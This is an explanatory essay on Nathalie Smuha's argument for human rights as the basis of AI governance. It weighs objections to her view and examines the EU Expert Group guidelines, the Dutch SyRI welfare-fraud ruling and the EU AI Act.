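# Nathalie Smuha on human rights as a basis for AI governance

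## What Smuha argues and why human rights were proposed as the standard

In the paper *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance: Promise, Pitfalls, Plea*, the legal scholar and philosopher Nathalie A. Smuha argues that human rights can serve as the moral standard for AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and practices through which societies decide what artificial intelligence people may build and use. She adds that endorsing human rights achieves little until someone works out how they apply to AI, writes them into concrete law where needed, strengthens enforcement, and secures the kind of society in which people can have rights at all.

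Smuha's paper defends human rights, though the word "beyond" in its title could suggest an attack on them. According to its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, Smuha wants to move beyond *calls* for a human-rights-based approach and start putting one into practice. Such an approach takes human rights as the standard for what people may build and use, and for who must answer for harm. In *'AI for Social Good'*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper, Cowls (2021) also reads it as a defence, in which Smuha grants that human rights have flaws and critics but still recommends them. The international lawyer Lane, in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, cites the paper as academic support for the approach.

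The paper is organized around the three terms in its subtitle. Under "promise" Smuha sets out what human rights offer. Under "pitfalls" she rebuts the charges that they are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract. Under "plea" she discusses the conditions human rights need in order to work. She circulated a preprint in the spring of 2020. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published the article online that year and included it in volume 34 in 2021, among the closing commentaries of a special issue on AI for social good.

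Smuha was at KU Leuven in Belgium when the paper came out, and joined the University of Toronto in August 2025 (Jackman Law, 2025). Before the paper, she had worked at the European Commission, the EU's executive, on the most prominent attempt to apply the approach she defends. She coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, as she states in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group's 52 independent experts adopted the guidelines, so Smuha knew first-hand how they were drafted and had some stake in their reputation.

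### Human rights as morality and as law

Human rights are entitlements that every person holds simply by being human. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) says that people hold them "from cradle to grave" and traces them to the idea that all humans have equal moral status. In this moral sense, torturing a prisoner violates a human right even if no local law forbids it. In the legal sense, a human right is a claim that a treaty, constitution or statute recognises and that a person can, at least in principle, take to court.

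The best-known list of human rights is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has 30 articles and was adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1948. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) groups Articles 3 to 21 as mainly civil and political rights, such as a fair trial, and Articles 22 to 27 as economic, social and cultural rights, such as education. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but later treaties gave human rights binding force, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The EU has its own list, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and uses "fundamental rights" for a set that largely overlaps with human rights.

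Smuha's work also refers repeatedly to democracy and the rule of law. Democracy is government by the people, who choose their lawmakers in free elections, may criticise them, and can vote them out. Under the rule of law, general and predictable laws bind public authorities and apply equally to everyone, and independent courts enforce them. Legal rights depend on both. For example, a right to privacy does little to protect someone under government surveillance if the ministry responsible also controls the judges.

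### From "good AI" to human rights

Smuha's argument starts from governments' desire for "good AI", an aim that hardly anyone disputes. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out in its *Research summary* (2020) of Smuha's paper that even a system intended for social good may serve one group to the detriment of another. For example, software that scores welfare claimants for likely fraud may save public money but also steer investigators towards immigrants. A regulator deciding whether to permit it needs some standard for judging it good or bad.

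Moral relativism is the view that moral standards hold only relative to a culture, time or group, so it provides no shared standard. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) describes a cultural version in which a person's own culture is the only source of standards for their moral views and conduct. This goes much further than the observation that cultures differ, which a defender of human rights can accept. Relativism can work in a market, where consumers can choose products that fit their own morals, but a public rule has to cover people who disagree. The welfare claimant never bought the scoring software, so consumer choice gives that person no say.

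Regulators therefore tend towards moral objectivism, the view that some moral standards hold for everyone. But objectivism alone does not identify those standards. A utilitarian and a Catholic may both be objectivists and agree on very little, and a regulator who adopted the morality of one would impose it on the other. The standard must also be one that people with different outlooks can accept.

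Smuha proposes human rights as the common standard. In 2019 Smuha had already called the existing body of human rights one of the "most viable conceptual candidates" in the search for moral universalism, and expected it to make the Expert Group's framework more acceptable outside Europe. The common standard can allow some local differences. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Smuha still sees value in attending to culture and context.

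### What rights offered that ethics codes did not

States across the world have formally recognised human rights, and many have put them in their constitutions, whereas a new list of AI values lacks such recognition. Human rights are also backed by existing law and by courts responsible for enforcing it. Judges have long weighed rights against one another and against the public interest, and according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Smuha considers this case law a resource for anyone assessing an AI system.

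Article 8 of the European Convention, on private life, shows the pattern this weighing follows. It lets a public authority interfere only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as public safety. If the police want to scan faces in a shopping street, Article 8 turns a general unease about surveillance into questions that a court can decide: which law permits the scanning, what aim it serves, and whether something less intrusive would do. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no weighing.

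Between 2016 and 2019, most organisations concerned about AI wrote codes of ethics instead. Smuha lists the Asilomar Principles, the Montreal Declaration and the AI4People initiative, as well as government efforts in Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai. She thought the proliferation of codes was good for debate but unhelpful to companies trying to find out which rules to follow. Human rights advocates objected. The Toronto Declaration of May 2018 called for protecting equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, but according to OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?*, the discussion stayed mostly with "ethical" guidance.

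Critics object to both the content and the enforcement of the codes. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2020), in *AI Governance by Human Rights Centered Design*, found it notably unclear which values and principles made up the "ethical" standards in a field where industry largely regulated itself. A company that writes its own code also interprets it, and no court rules on whether the company has broken it. Critics coined the term "ethics-washing" for using such principles as a substitute for regulation in order to avoid binding rules. Kate Jones, in a 2023 report for the policy institute Chatham House, argues that human rights provide the specificity, international legitimacy, and mechanisms for oversight and accountability that the codes lack. Donahoe and Metzger had already urged governments to use the existing human rights framework and spell out how it applies to digital societies, a position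 close to Smuha's.

This comparison sets human rights at their best against ethics codes at their worst, since human rights law also has enforcement problems. Shany, a human rights lawyer, writes that hopes for international human rights bodies, including that they would find ways to hold technology companies accountable, "remain largely unmet". Smuha herself argued in 2019 that AI governance needs both law and ethics, because the law can lag behind technology and can permit things that people ought not to do.

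### The approach at work in the 2019 Guidelines

The Expert Group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* is a voluntary ethics document with rights as its foundation. The Commission set the group up in June 2018 with members from universities, industry and civil society. The group published a draft that December, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and released the final text on 8 April 2019. Its rules called for consensus, which was hard to reach. According to Smuha, members argued about the risks of artificial general intelligence (a system able to learn any intellectual task a human can) until the last hour of the last meeting. She describes the decision to frame the document around fundamental rights as an important step towards common ground.

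The experts drew four principles from the EU Charter and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Autonomy corresponds to the Charter rights to dignity and liberty, prevention of harm to the right to physical and mental integrity, and fairness to non-discrimination and solidarity. Explicability means that people can find out how and why a system reached its result. Its link to the Charter is less direct, since no article mentions explaining an algorithm, but the experts connected it with the right to an effective remedy. A claimant flagged by software cannot properly contest the decision without some explanation of why they were flagged.

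The principles then yield seven requirements, which cover human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. A list of practical questions for developers and users of AI completes the document. For the fraud-scoring software, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

- **Assessment.** Because the system could harm claimants' rights, its makers examine that risk, much as EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data.
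- **Traceability.** They keep records of the data and the decision process, so that someone can later reconstruct why the system flagged a given person. Auditability goes with this. As the European Commission (2019) explained, it allows an assessment of the algorithms, data and design processes.
- **Redress.** A claimant whom the system wrongly flags has an accessible way to have the harm put right.

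The experts allowed trade-offs between principles but treated some rights, including human dignity, as absolute. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they said, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form.

All of this was advice, because an expert group has no power to make binding rules. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute overstates the force of the requirements when it writes that the Guidelines "imposed" them. In a second report in June 2019, the same experts recommended that lawmakers consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. In July 2020, the question list became what the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page describes as a checklist for self-assessment.

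In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital rights organisation Access Now identified two difficulties for any ethics guidelines: people disagree on ethical standards, and guidelines are voluntary. It credited the experts with tackling the first by founding their principles on human rights, but the second remained. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts an article by one member of the group under the heading "Ethics washing". The member called the result a compromise "of which I am not proud" but still the best in the world on its subject. So the Guidelines are decent evidence that rights can organise a detailed text that 52 people will sign despite their disagreements. They do not test the legal half of the promise, since nobody could go to court over a breach of them.

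### Whether agreement makes a standard right

Smuha's abstract describes a search for a "morally objective compass". Much of the support for human rights in that role, such as declarations, constitutions and the experts' consensus, is evidence that people accept them, not that they are objectively right. Many societies once accepted slavery, and an objectivist will say they were all wrong. If agreement made a standard right, the first abolitionists would have been mistaken until enough people joined them.

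Agreement can still count as evidence, as it does among witnesses, but how much depends on how people came to agree. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel observes that people support human rights for different reasons. Some believe that human life is sacred, some think of a contract between state and citizen, and some see human rights as a tried way of promoting welfare and limiting harm. Agreement reached in this way is some evidence, but a government's signature is weaker evidence because governments also sign for the sake of their reputation or under pressure. Smuha herself noted that states do not enforce the rights in the main UN texts universally or equally.

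The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 governments backed principles drawn from them a month later. In her 2019 article, Smuha took the support of China and Russia as a sign of acceptance beyond the West. She also observed that the OECD's principles were relatively abstract and left out what following them would require. This vagueness makes it harder to infer what a government believes from its support.

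Gabriel's own argument does not depend on objective truth. It relies on what the political philosopher John Rawls called "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks endorse the same principles, each for their own reasons. Gabriel argues that if such a consensus on human rights exists worldwide, developers can align AI with those rights without one group imposing its values on the rest. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) makes the same argument, and treats respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. An overlapping consensus gives a regulator legitimacy by letting it justify a rule to people who will never agree on the rule's foundations.

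A less charitable explanation is convenience. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, suggested that people turned to the Universal Declaration because no one seemed to know what "ethics" meant, and a clearly defined, single-page document looked like a solution. Canca called this a shortcut that does not solve the problem. The Expert Group's circumstances make this explanation somewhat plausible, since its 52 members had nine months and a duty to seek consensus, which gave them good reason to use an existing list. But even if they chose human rights for convenience, that would not show whether human rights are the right standard.

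Legitimacy is probably enough for regulators, but Smuha wants more. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's account, she holds that human rights ought to be universal and enforced despite the many violations of them, and no number of signatures can establish that "ought". The usual justification is the equal dignity of every human being, which a relativist will not accept. Without that justification, if the standard binds because people accept it, the argument no longer applies to a state that openly stops accepting it, whereas an objectivist could still call that state wrong. Governments can also accept the same right but disagree about what it requires. For example, two that have both signed up to privacy may disagree about whether the police may scan faces in a shopping street.

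## Four objections to human rights as a basis, and Smuha's replies

Two governments that disagree about face scanning may still agree that people have a right to privacy. But some critics reject human rights as the standard altogether, and Smuha answers four of their objections. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, some of her replies are much stronger than others.

### Too Western

Critics who call human rights too Western argue that the idea comes from European and American political thought, while other cultures have different values. They say that making it the standard for AI everywhere would therefore continue imperialism in another form. Smuha replies that nations across the world agreed to the Universal Declaration through international diplomacy. She maintains that human rights ought to be universal even though they are violated, because breaking a norm does not invalidate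 it.

The point about breaches is correct, but it doesn't address the objection that the West wrote the rules, which would stand even if every government obeyed them. The only remaining support is the diplomacy of 1948, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions: six communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Only four African countries belonged to the UN, and one of them was South Africa, whose government was then introducing apartheid. Colonial powers ruled nearly all the rest of Africa and much of South-East Asia, and the people there had no vote. The text was not purely Western, since the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik were among its main drafters, but they could not consent on behalf of people under colonial rule.

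Governments' later actions are better evidence. Koniakou (2022) points out in *From the “rush to ethics” to the “race for governance”* that most of the UN's 193 member states have ratified at least one major human rights treaty. Former colonies also helped change the content of human rights law. The two UN covenants of 1966 both open with the right of all peoples to self-determination, which does not appear in the Declaration. Ratification is still patchy, even among the countries that lead in AI. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has done the reverse.

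*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* concedes that Western states and campaign groups have at times used human rights for political ends, and that this legacy still affects them. It also notes that people now often invoke human rights to resist interference with their ability to govern themselves. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, adds that regional and national courts have adapted the rights to local settings, so the rights have gained acceptance through use. These replies are better than Smuha's because they rely on what people outside the West have done with human rights since 1948.

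A harder version of the objection concerns what the rights contain. Dorine van Norren criticises AI guidelines from the perspective of Ubuntu, a system of thought that originated with the Bantu peoples of Africa. Frank-Siegel (2022) summarises this critique in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Ubuntu*. Ubuntu's central idea, "I am because we are", is that a person exists through relations to other people, to ancestors and to those not yet born. This conflicts with the Declaration's picture of the person as a separate individual. The two also overlap, since Article 27 of the Declaration gives everyone a share in the benefits of science, and Ubuntu favours sharing over competition.

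The difference matters for care robots, for example. A human rights assessment would cover an elderly resident's privacy, safety and consent. Van Norren worries that robots brought in to supplement human carers will gradually replace them, and that the relationship of care will disappear. This could happen even if the resident consented to every step. Existing law has some room for such concerns, but *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) calls cultural rights a neglected category of human rights.

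Smuha can fairly deny that human rights belong to the West, but she has not shown that current human rights law gives relational values enough weight. She could not show this by counting votes or ratifications.

### Too individualistic

Some critics find human rights too individualistic. If a health service wanted every patient's records to train a system that predicts epidemics, and some patients refused, these critics would see a private interest blocking a public good. Smuha replies that protecting individuals benefits everyone, because people who are free, healthy and well educated are more aware of what society needs and more willing to act on it. She adds that the law already allows courts to limit most human rights for the sake of other people and the public.

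Courts do this with a proportionality test, which includes the questions Article 8 raises about police face scanning: whether it has a basis in law, what its aim is, and whether something less intrusive would do. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, people must also be able to find the law and foresee how the police will use it, and the law must contain safeguards against arbitrary use. The scanning must also meet a pressing social need, and its benefit must be proportionate to the intrusion.

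Courts ruled against police use of face recognition in two cases, for different reasons. In *Bridges*, which a Cardiff man brought against the South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the legal basis was inadequate because it left officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, Moscow police had used face recognition to identify a man who staged a peaceful solo protest in the metro. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that this met no pressing social need. Neither court treated privacy as overriding every public interest, so Smuha's second reply refutes the simple form of the objection.

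But *Bridges* also supports a subtler form of the objection. Su argues that cases like this one use privacy as a shield against the state but don't address the surveillance economy that makes the technology so common. An even clearer example is the Court of Appeal's reasoning that a negligible intrusion on one passer-by does not become weightier because the cameras scanned many other people too. On that reasoning, a hundred thousand negligible intrusions remain negligible, even though life in a city changes when the police can identify anyone in a crowd. Smuha addresses this gap in her later work on societal harm.

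Litigation has a similar bias. Su cites studies finding that when courts in the Global South enforced social rights, the benefits tended to go to the middle and upper classes rather than the poor. But Su sees room for a more structural approach, and notes that the European Court has sometimes required states to change their institutions as well as compensate a victim.

The legal scholar Teo (2025), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, defends human rights differently, by denying that they are individualistic. Trade union rights, family rights and the right to vote make sense only among other people. Lawyers once described even privacy as a right "to be let alone", but the European Court now reads Article 8 as protecting the right to develop relationships with other human beings. Teo's defence is stronger than Smuha's first reply, which justifies people's freedom by its benefits to society.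 That reply would give no reason to prefer a free population if an obedient one turned out to be just as healthy and public-spirited.

Smuha's second reply also has a drawback, because the more readily courts limit a right for the public good, the less it protects an unpopular person. Teo reports that the lawyer Guglielmo Verdirame calls balancing rights in this way a "category error", because it turns them into a utilitarian calculation. Teo answers that a democratic state has the legitimacy to strike such balances. This is plausible for a parliament, but it doesn't justify a technology company weighing its users' rights against its own revenue.

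### Too narrow

Human rights law developed mainly to restrain governments in their dealings with individuals, which lawyers call vertical effect. But private companies build most AI, including much of what governments use. A job applicant rejected by a company's software might therefore have no human rights claim against the company. Smuha replies that human rights increasingly have horizontal effect, meaning that they apply between private parties, because the state has a duty to protect people from one another.

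A Swedish case that the Council of Europe cites shows how this works. A landlord evicted a family for refusing to take down the satellite dish they used to watch television in Arabic and Farsi, and a Swedish court upheld the eviction. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the family's freedom to receive information. The landlord was a private company, but the Court ruled against Sweden because Swedish courts had failed to protect the family. This kind of horizontal effect is indirect because it reaches private parties through the state.

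According to *Digital rights and the outer limits of international human rights law*, obligations on governments to regulate private business are part of a wider development in the field, so Smuha describes the direction of the law correctly. Koniakou doubts that the law goes far enough. Under the indirect model, a person's protection against a company depends on whether their government can and will pass suitable laws. Technology companies lobby against such laws, and governments that want their investment have reason to listen. Suing a foreign company is hard because courts may decline jurisdiction, and suing one's own government for inaction is slow and expensive. AI makes this harder because a job applicant may never learn that software screened their CV, let alone that it was biased against their religion.

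The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies but are not binding. Koniakou therefore proposes a treaty that would impose human rights duties directly on companies that develop and deploy AI, regardless of national law. A UN working group has been drafting a treaty on business and human rights since 2014.

Koniakou's diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy relies on the same governments. States would have to ratify the treaty, and their courts would have to enforce it against companies those states are eager to attract. Koniakou hopes the treaty could even reach companies in countries that have not signed, and offers the EU's data protection law as a model. That law reaches foreign companies because they want European customers and European regulators can fine them. A treaty without comparable enforcement would add duties but change little else.

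Extending human rights obligations to companies can also leave the state unconstrained. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, describes how, in China, data protection rules bind companies in their dealings with citizens while the state keeps its access to the data without meaningful independent oversight. Such rules have horizontal effect, against companies, but not vertical effect, against the state, which is the most dangerous party for a Chinese dissident.

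Teo raises a different worry about scope, which would remain even if every company were bound by human rights. To bring a claim, a person usually has to know that they have suffered a significant harm, and Teo identifies three ways AI can wrong people without causing such a harm.

The first problem is that software infers what someone is like from others with similar data, using groups that may change by the hour and that the person has no say in. People also struggle to find anyone to compare themselves with, because each sees a personalised version of a service. The second problem is optimisation, which replaces a complicated situation with whatever a computer can measure. In Spain, an algorithm that assessed the danger to women who reported abuse gave lower scores to those without children at home, although this is a poor guide to whether a woman is about to be attacked. Third, deepfakes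 and the amplification of false content can weaken people's shared means of telling what is true, so citizens might formally keep every right but lose the conditions for using them.

Some of Teo's examples are weaker evidence against human rights law than others. One is SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that treated things such as water usage as possible signs of cheating. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that it violated the right to private life, so human rights law dealt with at least one case of harmful optimisation. The loss of shared truth is a better example of a gap in that law. A judge cannot easily say whose right has been violated when fakes spread widely, and the state's duty to protect each individual does not answer that question.

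Human rights may also cover too few subjects. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* observes that they largely do not address how much inequality a society should permit. A company could respect every right while AI made its owners vastly richer than everyone else. Smuha can accept this, since a standard can be necessary without covering all of ethics, but horizontal effect does not resolve the objection.

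### Too abstract

One objection is that human rights are too abstract to guide practice. The right to respect for private life, for example, does not specify how long a shop may keep its camera footage, while a rule such as "delete it after 30 days" does. Smuha argues that this generality is an advantage, drawing on the distinction between principles and rules. Rules are concrete and give consistent results, but they fit unforeseen situations badly. The 30-day rule would not cover software that extracts a customer's mood from the footage and then deletes the video, but the principle of respect for private life would still apply. Smuha adds that principles and rules work together, because principles often develop into rules as people apply them over time.

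The history of the European Convention supports her. The Convention dates from 1950, but the European Court treats it as a "living instrument" and interprets it in light of present conditions. The Court has applied the Convention's provisions to data interception, biometric data, the internet and face recognition, according to the Council of Europe, and none of these applications required a new right.

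But open wording makes outcomes harder to predict. Human rights law forbids "arbitrary" interference with privacy, and the Global Solutions Initiative considers how this applies to data collection in public spaces. If a sign warns people before they enter, but nobody asks for their consent, reasonable people can disagree about whether the interference is arbitrary. A company may learn the answer only after it has built the system and someone has sued.

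Judges add to the variation through the margin of appreciation, a doctrine by which the European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities some freedom in how they apply the Convention, on the ground that they usually know local needs and conditions better than an international court. The extent of that freedom depends on the case and the right at stake. (The Court belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, although the Montreal AI Ethics Institute places the doctrine "under the EU".) Critics say the doctrine lets states weaken the rights, but Smuha values the nuance that comes from deferring to people closer to the case. The Court has also limited this freedom in a way that matters for AI, by holding that a state that claims a pioneering role in a new technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance.

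The margin of appreciation helps Smuha answer the charge that human rights are too Western, because it lets countries apply the same right differently. But those differences also mean that a developer may find a system lawful in one country and unlawful in the next, so she can reduce either problem only by making the other somewhat worse.

Human rights law is still fairly specific compared with ethics codes. Su cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who counted at least 21 definitions of fairness. Su argues that decades of court decisions narrow the choice. But court decisions help less with automated systems that make millions of decisions. Teo, drawing on the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, gives the example of hate speech. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action lists six factors for deciding whether speech amounts to incitement, including its context and the speaker's intent. A social media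 platform cannot weigh all six for every post, so it has to choose an error rate, in effect deciding how many innocent posts it will delete to catch one that incites hatred. Human rights law deals with individual cases and offers little guidance on that choice.

Smuha's reply therefore successfully defends principles but does not answer the engineer's question. She seems to agree, since the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports her view that human rights give AI governance a direction but not its components.

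### Closure and co-optation

In *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, Gray criticises Smuha by name, saying that writers like her favour human rights law because of the "moral certainty and political closure it seems to offer". Gray wants to keep human rights but prefers an "agonistic" understanding, in which conflict over their meaning is valuable. People who lack power can then use human rights to make new demands, including for changes to the social order. Gray also draws on decolonial writers who trace part of the idea's history to colonised people's struggles to affirm their own humanity. If experts settle what human rights require and turn the result into assessments, people who live with AI may lose their say, and perhaps nobody will ask whether a state should have biometric surveillance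 at all.

The charge of moral certainty has some basis, since Smuha wants an objective standard. The charge of closure is less fair, because her defence of abstract principles depends on people reinterpreting them as circumstances change, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that she wants wide public debate about how to enforce them. Gray's alternative has its own difficulty, because a regulator must eventually permit or forbid a system. Some rights, such as free speech and protest, must also be reasonably secure before powerless people can contest anything. Gray's argument is stronger on who takes part. In her replies, Smuha explains how judges and national authorities can adapt human rights, but says much less about how a refugee or a welfare claimant could.

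Su's criticisms are more practical. Su argues that human rights law often fails to provide a remedy, especially where courts are weak or the government itself is responsible. If a company helps the Chinese authorities track Uyghurs by face recognition, Su sees no clear legal remedy, only the option of mobilising public opinion. Smuha can accept this criticism, because she calls for stronger enforcement later in her paper.

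Su's other worry is co-optation, in which companies adopt the language and procedures of human rights without changing what they do. After a UN investigation found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, the company commissioned an outside human rights assessment. According to Su, the assessment concluded that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any human rights harm there. The researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal found that it had not adequately examined the most serious effects. A company can also use such an assessment as evidence in its favour when someone complains.

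This is more difficult for Smuha, because she answers the objection about abstraction by turning principles into concrete requirements, which a company can meet on paper. A company that must list ten risks in an assessment can do so even if the system should not exist. Her four replies don't prevent this. Preventing it requires regulators or courts that are independent of the company, can investigate beyond its documents, and can stop a system even when the paperwork is complete.

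## What must be added before human rights can govern AI

Independent courts and regulators are part of what Smuha asks for in the "plea" of her title. In the abstract that The Living Library reproduces, she argues that a rights-based framework for AI risks failing unless four conditions hold:

1. Someone clarifies how human rights apply to AI and how people can enforce them.
2. Lawmakers adopt legal rules that make those rights concrete, where appropriate.
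3. Governments strengthen the existing means of enforcement.
4. Society secures the underlying infrastructure, such as democracy and the rule of law, that makes human rights possible in the first place.

### Why declaring a right is not enough

Suppose software wrongly marks a man as a likely benefit cheat. He has a right to respect for his private life, but his lawyer has to show that a mark in a database interferes with it and that a particular body is responsible. According to the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), written to prepare a treaty on AI, existing human rights treaties apply whatever the technology, but many AI systems are opaque and involve so many organisations that it is difficult to say who caused a bad result. When a system judges millions of people, even a tiny error rate can harm thousands. If nobody clarifies how the right applies, the man may not know that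 he has a claim, and the developer may not know that the law requires anything.

Even a right that clearly applies leaves many questions unsettled until a court rules on it. A statute could settle some of them in advance, for instance by requiring the authorities to notify each person the software flags. Smuha adds "where appropriate" because the general right must remain available for situations that lawmakers did not foresee.

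Rules also need someone able to detect a breach. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Smuha thinks that giving regulators more power is not enough if they do not understand the systems, and that the law should therefore place some of the responsibility on developers. She wants developers to learn their legal and moral obligations, and lawyers to learn how AI works. A developer who knows little law might delete ethnicity from the data and assume the system can no longer discriminate, even though postcodes reveal much the same information, and a lawyer who knows little about software might accept that assumption.

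All of this depends on judges who can rule against the government and a government that obeys them, so Smuha adds a fourth condition.

### SyRI before a Dutch court

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which the Dutch government used to detect welfare and tax fraud, is a good test of the first three conditions. It grew out of older practices, including a project that began in 2005 and compared water companies' consumption figures with the living situations of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. SyRI had a basis in statute from 2014.

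The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how the system worked. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI. An agency linked their files and replaced people's names with codes. A risk model then gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for rarer indicators. If the total passed a fixed threshold, analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the decrypted data and removed false hits. The minister could then issue a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person.

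Several organisations sued the state in March 2018, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy and civil rights groups, and a body that defends the privacy of psychotherapists' clients. Two authors and a national council of benefit clients sued with them, but the court declared those claims inadmissible. The trade union federation FNV joined the case. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned the court in a brief that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

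The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private life. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled in their favour, though it accepted much of the state's case. It agreed that fraud was costly enough to create a pressing social need, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. The state lost because the legislation contained too few safeguards:

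- **Secrecy.** The law did not disclose which facts counted as signs of fraud or how the model worked. A person could hardly contest a risk report, and nobody outside could check whether the model linked risk to poverty or an immigrant background. The state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it labelled as problem districts.
- **No independent review.** The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that they left out. The bodies that wanted to use SyRI decided for themselves which data they needed, and no independent party reviewed the whole project beforehand.

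The court therefore held that the provisions on SyRI did not bind the successful claimants or the people they represented. It did not decide whether SyRI had in fact discriminated, whether a risk report was the kind of automated decision that EU data protection law restricts, or whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough. It also did not rule on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and it refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data.

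The Hague District Court could not determine what kind of software SyRI was. The government's legal advisers had associated it with self-learning systems, while the state called it a simple decision tree. The state kept the model secret, saying that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted for its ruling that SyRI did not currently use deep learning, but said it could not verify the state's description.

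The case went fairly well on Smuha's first condition. Judges applied a provision from 1950 to algorithmic risk scoring and derived a usable requirement that outsiders must be able to verify such a system or have other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. But this was one district court, and its reasoning does not bind courts elsewhere.

SyRI shows that a legislature can appear to meet Smuha's second condition without meeting it. The Netherlands already had detailed legal rules that listed the permitted data, limited how long officials could keep it and imposed confidentiality. These rules defined the government's power much more concretely than the citizen's right.

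Enforcement worked, but the ruling came six years after the legislation took effect and almost two years after the claimants sued. Organisations had to bring the case partly because people often did not know that SyRI had flagged them. Since the model remained secret, the court could review only the legislation, not the software. Smuha is right that lawyers need technical knowledge, but they also need access to the system. Without it, even a lawyer who understood decision trees perfectly could not have told whether SyRI's was biased.

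### The EU AI Act

A few weeks after the Expert Group published its second report in June 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, then the incoming Commission president, promised legislation. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In the chapter *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha (2025) and the legal scholar Karen Yeung say that nobody will ever know whether the experts' report was a catalyst. There is even less reason to credit Smuha's 2021 paper with prompting the legislation.

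The Act does much of what the second condition demands. It turns requirements like those in the voluntary Guidelines into law and applies them directly to private companies as well as public bodies. It also bans some uses outright, so that nobody has to weigh rights against benefits in each case. The original bans cover:

- manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities
- certain kinds of social scoring
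- predicting crime by an individual without human involvement
- recognising emotions at work and in education
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build databases
- inferring sensitive traits, such as religion, from biometric data
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

The exceptions let police use live facial recognition to search for victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve this beforehand. Smuha and Yeung fear that cities will install cameras for these cases and that police will gradually use them more widely.

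The Act classes a second group of systems as "high-risk", including software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or reclaim them (Annex III). Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, check their data for bias and enable human oversight. These rules could have exposed some of SyRI's faults, but the Act might not have covered SyRI. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which might exclude a decision tree if officials had fixed every step in advance. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether the definition covers a system if the government keeps its model secret.

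Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before some high-risk systems go into use. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could follow, and what it will do if harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III uses, and to all users of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A private employer that screens job applicants with AI therefore does not have to carry one out.

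The article also leaves the assessment to the organisation that wants to use the system. The Hague court criticised SyRI for a similar arrangement. Smuha and Yeung expect the assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, especially since the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify it. Their prediction is plausible but untested, because the duty to assess does not yet apply.

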